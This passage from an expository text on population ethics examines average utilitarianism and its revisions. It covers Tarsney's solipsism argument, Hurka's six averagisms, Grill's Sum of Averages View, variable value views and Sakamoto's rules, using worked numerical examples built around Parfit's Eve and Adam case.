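With a large background population, the average principle can also give enormous weight to human survival. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in an earlier version of their paper, compare two ways of improving the world when the background average is zero and the present generation consists of ten billion people at level 1. We could raise everyone alive today to level 1.5, or we could prevent a catastrophe, allowing 10¹⁷ future people to live at level 2. Without a background population, the average principle implies that preventing the catastrophe is about twice as valuable. With a background population of 10¹³, it is about 4,000 times as valuable. With 10²⁰, it is about 40 million times as valuable, which is also the figure a critical-level principle gives.

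But an averagist who relies on the actual population loses the main advantage of averaging. Tarsney and Thomas note that their results make the Repugnant Conclusion harder to avoid. Suppose the background population is Kitcher's 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals, with an average welfare of exactly zero. Adding ten billion people at level 100 gives an overall average of about 0.0000015. Adding 10²⁰ people at level 0.00001 gives about 0.0000099, so the average principle ranks the huge population of barely worthwhile lives higher. If the background average is below zero, the principle even favours adding people whose lives are slightly bad but better than that average.

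An averagist could reduce the background population by ignoring animals, but past humans still outnumber present ones by more than ten to one. Ignoring everyone our choices cannot affect would reduce it further. Tarsney and Thomas object that it is hard to see why improving the part of the world in our causal future should count in favour of an act that makes the whole world worse. They also show that two people who average this way at different times can end up with an outcome that both consider worse than one they could have had.

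### Nearly empty worlds

The appeal to the actual population also assumes that we know the world is large. Tarsney (2021), in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, considers an averagist who is even slightly unsure of this. In a population of n, giving one person one more unit of well-being raises the average by 1/n, so the same benefit matters far more in a nearly empty world than in a crowded one.

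Tarsney imagines an averagist called Ava who assigns a probability of one in a billion to solipsism, the hypothesis that she is the only person who exists. She believes that if solipsism is false, there are 10¹⁸ individuals whose well-being counts. She can take one unit of well-being for herself or give a thousand units each to a thousand others.

| Option | Gain in the average if others exist | Gain if only Ava exists | Expected gain |
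|---|---|---|---|
| Help the others | 10⁻¹² | 0 | about 10⁻¹² |
| Help herself | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | about 10⁻⁹ |

Helping herself has a thousand times the expected value of helping the others, although she is almost certain that helping them would do a million times more good. If she maximises expected value, what she should do depends on the tiny chance that the world is nearly empty. The convergence with a critical-level view is then little help to her, because it requires a large background population, which would not exist if solipsism were true.

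An averagist could ignore very small probabilities, but the problem also arises with larger ones. Tarsney describes an averagist who is 99 per cent confident that 10⁵⁰ individuals will ever exist and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of only 10²⁰. A benefit of a given size raises the average 10³⁰ times more in the smaller world, so she should plan almost entirely for that world, even though she considers it unlikely.

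Another way out is to change how averagists deal with risk. One proposal divides the expected total of well-being by the expected number of people, which stops small populations from dominating. Tarsney shows that this can favour an option that is certain to turn out worse. Suppose that a fair coin decides the outcome:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected total ÷ expected population |
|---|---|---|---|
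| First | 1 person at 10 | 9 people at 20 | 19 |
| Second | 9 people at 11 | 1 person at 21 | 12 |

The second option has the higher average however the coin lands, but the proposed rule favours the first.

*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead argues for giving solipsism a lower probability. It appeals to the self-indication assumption, on which your own existence is evidence that many people exist. The assumption would greatly reduce the weight of nearly empty worlds, but it also seems to favour worlds with infinitely many people, where an averagist could almost certainly do nothing to change the average.

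## Revised averages and what they say about the case

An averagist who cannot accept the verdict on the addition version can revise the principle. The simplest revision leaves some people out of the average.

### Averaging over fewer people

If we leave the dead out of the average, the ancient Egyptians no longer affect whether a child's birth makes things better. But, as Parfit objected, we could then raise the average by killing people. The blog post *Killing and Average Utility* (2010) quotes a reply by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who argues that an acceptable moral theory would need constraints against taking lives as well as principles about population. Such constraints would forbid an averagist from killing anyone, but they would not change the ranking of outcomes. If a plague killed everyone below the average, nobody would have violated a constraint, and the outcome would still rank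 as an improvement on the restricted average.

Another option is to count everyone who is alive now or will live later. Killing then loses its advantage, because the victims still count toward the average. Parfit answers with a case he calls How Only France Survives. In one future, every nation prospers, and for many centuries the French are the best off. In the other, a disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and French scientists can produce only enough antidote for France. The surviving French are slightly worse off, partly because they can no longer import foreign art, literature and technology.

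Suppose, using invented figures, that in the first future 10 billion French people live at level 100 and 990 billion others live at level 80, for an average of 80.2. In the second, 10 billion French people live at level 98 and the last 8 billion people elsewhere live at level 70, for an average of about 85.6. The second future has the higher average, although both groups are worse off than their counterparts in the first. This is like the addition version, except that the best-off group also gains from the existence of the others.

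Restricting the average in this way does not help with Eve and Adam either. If they are alive when the billion billion people come into existence, everyone counts and the average still falls from 100 to 99, so the verdict that Parfit calls absurd still follows. If they have already died, only the extra people count, and the verdict no longer follows because we have to compare an average of 99 with an empty future, which has no average.

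McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, considers a different restriction, averaging only over people whose well-being we know about, because we could never calculate the average for everyone who ever lives. In McMahan's example, we know about 10,000 living people and a million people from the recent past, all at level 1. We can add either 100,000 people at level 5 or 1,000 people at level 50.

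| People already in the average | Average after adding 100,000 at 5 | Average after adding 1,000 at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The living and the recent past (1,010,000) | 1.36 | 1.05 |
| The living only (10,000) | 4.64 | 5.45 |

Adding the larger group is better if we count the recent past; otherwise, adding the smaller group is better. Even someone who intends to count the past would change their answer if they discovered records of the million. McMahan concludes that only the average over everyone who ever lives avoids arbitrary limits of this kind, and that is the version the Eve and Adam case applies to.

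### Several theories under one name

Hurka (1982) points out in *Average Utilitarianisms* that critics often treat "average utilitarianism" as one theory when there are at least six. Each has to combine happiness across people and across times. It can sum or average at each step, and the order of the steps matters.

The average principle sums happiness within each life and then averages across lives. Hurka agrees that it does not favour killing happy people, but objects that it could require humanity to die out. If past lives averaged 100,000 units of happiness and future lives would contain only 90,000, every future life would lower the average. A theory that averages across the people alive at each moment, and then sums those averages over time, would favour humanity's survival. But it would require us to kill someone who enjoys 900 units a year in a world where almost everyone else enjoys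 1,000.

Both theories sum across times and average across people, and Hurka doubts that anything justifies treating times and people differently. Averaging across both removes the inconsistency, but the resulting theories can favour both killing and extinction. One of them implies that we should kill a person whose happiness is about to drop from 1,000 units a year to 900, because the remaining years would lower the average for that person's life.

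To apply these theories to Parfit's case, suppose that everyone lives for 100 years, and that Eve and Adam each have one unit of happiness a year while the others each have 0.99.

| Method | Eve and Adam alone | Others live at the same time | Others live later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum each life, then average across people | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Average across people each year, then sum the years | 100 | 99 | 199 |
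| Average each life per year, then average across people | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Average across people each year, then average the years | 1 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

The remaining two theories sum across people and average across times. They count the extra people as an enormous improvement, but Hurka thinks they are probably the least attractive of the six, since they also share many of the total principle's faults. Of the four theories in the table, only the one that sums yearly averages ranks the larger history higher, and only if the extra people live later.

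### The Sum of Averages View

Grill also adds up averages over time, but in a way that does not reward early deaths. The Sum of Averages View divides history into periods, such as years, and assigns each life to the period in which it begins. If m people are born in period t, at levels w₁ to wₘ, then:

- Average for the period: aₜ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ) / m
- Value of a history with T periods = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T

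Grill uses the date of birth because other ways of assigning lives to periods can make an early death count as an improvement. Suppose we counted each life in every year it lasted and added up the yearly averages. One person lives for 80 years with a lifetime level of 90, and another could live for 80 years at level 50 or die at 70 with a level of 48. The total is 80 × 70 = 5,600 if the second person lives to 80 and 70 × 69 + 10 × 90 = 5,730 if that person dies at 70, so dying earlier comes out better. When a life counts only in its birth period, an early death can affect the value only by changing how good the life was.

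Suppose that Eve and Adam come into existence in the same year. If the billion billion people are born in that year too, the value falls from 100 to about 99. If they are all born in one later year, it rises to 199, and if their births are spread over ten later years, it rises to 1,090. The replacement version also depends on timing. If the billion billion people are all born in one year, the value is 99, which is less than the 100 for Eve and Adam. If their births are spread over two years, it is 198.

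So the Sum of Averages View avoids the verdict that Parfit calls absurd only when the extra people are born later. In Parfit's illustration of mere addition, the two groups live at the same time on opposite sides of the Atlantic, so some of them would share birth years. Even when the view ranks the larger history higher, the number of extra people makes no difference. One person born in a later year at level 99 would also raise the value to 199.

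To avoid sharp lines between periods, Grill suggests giving each year the average for all lives that begin within 15 years before or after it. Eve and Adam then count in 31 yearly averages, for a total value of 3,100. Adding the others in the same year lowers this to about 3,069, while adding them one year later raises it to about 3,169. The gain now grows gradually with the delay, but a delay of one year still changes whether the extra people make the history better or worse.

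Grill would apply the view only to future people with positive well-being, and would value existing people in some other way. If Eve and Adam are already alive, the averages exclude them, and the extra people add 99 for each year in which any of them are born. But someone comparing the two histories before anybody existed would have to include Eve and Adam, and could reach the opposite conclusion.

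On this view, humanity's survival also has value, because each period adds to the sum. This leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion that Hurka had noticed in 1982. In Grill's example, 5 million years at level 1,000 are worth no more than 5 billion years at level 1. Grill is willing to accept this, but suggests that anyone who is not could give extra weight to high averages.

### Neighbours in time

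In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) argue that the Sum of Averages View avoids only the most literal form of the Egyptology objection. An ancient Mesoamerican woman deciding whether to have a child could not have known about her contemporaries in Egypt, but on this view their well-being would partly determine whether the child's birth made things better. If animals count, a couple might have reason to avoid conceiving in a year when vast numbers of cicadas hatch, because their happy child would have less effect on the average that year.

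Grill accepts that the value of future people depends on their contemporaries. Grill finds it plausible that if we arrange a benefit for someone born in 2207 and then learn that twice as many people will be born that year as we expected, the benefit is worth half as much as we thought. On this approach, what matters is how well each generation does as a whole. Tarsney and colleagues reply that a birth cohort is only a collection of people who happen to be born at about the same time, and has no interests apart from theirs.

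Special relativity adds a complication, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events came first. If Parfit's extra people live in a remote galaxy, some observers could place their births in Eve and Adam's year, giving a value of 99, and others in a later year, giving 199. A defender would have to say either that value depends on the observer's motion or that one observer's calendar is correct.

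The most serious objection is that, on this view, a change that makes everyone worse off can count as an improvement. In an example from Tarsney and colleagues, two people are born in the first period at levels 21 and 31, and a third is born in the second period at level 11. The averages are 26 and 11, which sum to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period and everyone loses one point, the first period contains one person at 30, and the second contains two people at 10 and 20. The averages are then 30 and 15, so the sum rises to 45, even though the same three people exist and all are worse off. Moving the middle person raises both averages because that person was below the first period's average and is above the second's.

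A revised average can also rank a history higher when Eve and Adam are both worse off. If they are born in the same year and live at level 100, their history is worth 100. If Adam is born a year later and both live at level 51, it is worth 102. Under Grill's moving average, Adam would have to be born about thirty years after Eve for this to happen. This result seems worse than the one the revision was meant to avoid, because here people lose something. The average and total principles both avoid it, since the average and the sum fall when the same people all become worse off.

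### Giving numbers a value that levels off

Variable value views instead change the average principle's indifference to population size. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, builds on the common belief that extra people matter less as the population grows. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, reports that Hurka compares this with our attitude to endangered species, whose last few members we try hard to save.

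These views multiply average well-being by a function of population size that rises quickly at first and then levels off. A simple example is:

Value = average × n/(n + 1,000)

Since the average times n is the total, this equals the total divided by n + 1,000. We would get the same value by adding 1,000 imaginary people at level zero to every history and taking the ordinary average. The value is roughly proportional to the total in a small population, where the imaginary people make up most of the denominator, and close to the average in a large one, where they have little effect.

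Eve and Adam alone have a value of 100 × 2/1,002, or about 0.2. The billion billion people have a value of about 99, whether they live instead of Eve and Adam or in addition to them. The view therefore reverses the average principle's verdict in both versions. Sider agrees that Hurka's theory avoids the problem of Adam and Eve.

But the problem returns if we begin with more people. Under this formula, adding someone makes a history better only if that person's level is above the history's current value. When only Eve and Adam exist, that value is 0.2, so adding almost any good life improves the history. With 99,000 people at level 100, the value is 99. With a trillion, it is almost exactly 100, and adding Parfit's billion billion people at level 99 lowers it to about 99.000001.

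The belief that motivates the view does not support this result. It gives us a reason to think that, after a trillion people, the newcomers add almost nothing, but not that they make things worse. Under the formula, they make things worse only because it still contains the average.

Hurka accepts that adding a person with a good but below-average life can sometimes make the world worse. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a similar theory, which multiplies total well-being by a factor that shrinks as the population grows. Ng (1989) shows in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?* that this theory meets all of Parfit's requirements except the one about mere addition. But for impartial comparisons, Ng prefers the total principle and accepts the Repugnant Conclusion.

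A defender could make the function level off more slowly. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, examine how slowly it would have to do so. They imagine a vast future in which most people live much better than a happy professor in a rich country today, and assume that adding such a professor would not make the world worse. Suppose that the future contains a trillion people at level 100 and that the professor lives at level 50. The constant in the simple formula would then have to rise from 1,000 to at least a trillion. But with a constant of one trillion, any population of more than 100 trillion people at level 1 is better than ten billion people at level 100. The view still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in its general form, but it accepts many particular rankings of the same kind.

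Sider describes a compromise between the total and average principles, called Geometrism, that never counts mere addition as bad. It ranks people with good lives from best off to worst off and gives each a slightly smaller weight than the one before, for example 1, 0.999, 0.999² and so on. With these weights, the outcome with only Eve and Adam has a value of 199.9, and adding the others raises it to about 99,000. If we start with a trillion people at level 100 instead, adding the others still raises the value, but only by a tiny amount.

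As Greaves explains, geometrism has the drawback of favouring inequality. With these weights, one person at 100 and another at 20 have a value of 119.98, while two people at 60.01 have a value of about 119.96. The equal outcome ranks lower despite its higher total. Sider offers the theory only to show that a compromise need not imply that adding good lives is bad, and he does not recommend it.

### Limits within a period and the Absurd Conclusion

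Grill proposes a related addition to the Sum of Averages View, a separate bonus for having enough people in each period. For example, each of the first million good lives to begin in a period might add 0.0001, making the largest possible bonus 100. Eve and Adam's history is then worth 100.0002, and adding the billion billion people in the same year raises it to about 199. But if a million people at level 100 are already born in that year, the bonus is at its maximum, and adding the others lowers the value from 200 to 199.

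Parfit had considered limiting the value that good lives can add within any one period, but rejected this because it leads to what he called the Absurd Conclusion. If the badness of miserable lives has no such limit, the same lives can together be very good or very bad depending on when people live them. He imagines an enormous population in which one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living, while nearly everyone else lives far better than most people do now.

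Suppose that good lives can contribute at most 1,000 points in a century and that each miserable life subtracts 100. If ten billion people, one of them miserable, live in each of 1,000 centuries, each century is worth 900 points, for a total of 900,000. If they all live in one century, the good lives still contribute only 1,000 points and the 1,000 miserable lives subtract 100,000, for a total of −99,000. Parfit could not believe that a difference in timing alone matters so much.

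We could avoid this by also limiting the badness of miserable lives, as the simple variable value formula does. But if ten million people already live at level −100, adding a billion billion more lowers the value by only about a hundredth of a point. Parfit found such a limit much more implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. He therefore removed the limit on good lives instead, at least for those above a certain quality. Adding Eve and Adam's billion billion companions would then be a great improvement.

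Grill's theory seems open to the same objection, since it averages good future lives within periods and values miserable ones separately. Grill does not find it absurd that timing matters, because it seems better for every generation to do well than for some to do well and others badly. But in Parfit's example, the proportion of miserable people is the same in every century.

### Avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion as well

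Variable value views that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion generally imply the Sadistic Conclusion. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* proves this for a broad class of such views. Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, constructs rules that avoid both. One of these rules adds two quantities. The first rises with total well-being but has an upper limit. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's well-being (the nth root of the product of all n people's levels), or zero if anyone's level is zero or below.

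If the first quantity is 1,000 × total/(total + 1,000), Eve and Adam's history has a value of about 267, and adding the others raises it to about 1,099. But adding the same others to a trillion people at level 100 lowers the value from 1,100 to 1,099, so the objection returns, as it does for Hurka's theory. The rule is also fragile, because adding one person at level zero to the trillion reduces the geometric mean to zero and the value to 1,000. Sakamoto regards this as unacceptable, since a single neutral life could spoil a galactic utopia.

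Another of Sakamoto's rules avoids stronger versions of both conclusions. To compare populations of different sizes, it adds imaginary copies of the smaller population's best-off member until the sizes match, then ranks the two populations by their worst-off members. It treats Eve and Adam's history as containing a billion billion and two people at level 100, and so ranks it above a history in which almost everyone is at 99. The rule therefore agrees with the average principle on the addition version. Sakamoto also proves that no rule can avoid both stronger conclusions while meeting a set of standard conditions, including continuity and a minimal concern for equality.

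The table shows whether the history with the billion billion people is better or worse under the main theories. It assumes that these people are all born in one year, and that the people in the history without them are also all born in one year.

| Theory | Instead of Eve and Adam | In addition to Eve and Adam | In addition to a trillion people at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average principle | Worse | Worse | Worse |
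| Sum of Averages View, same birth year | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Sum of Averages View, later birth year | Worse | Better | Better |
| Variable value view, average × n/(n + 1,000) | Better | Better | Worse |
| Total principle | Better | Better | Better |
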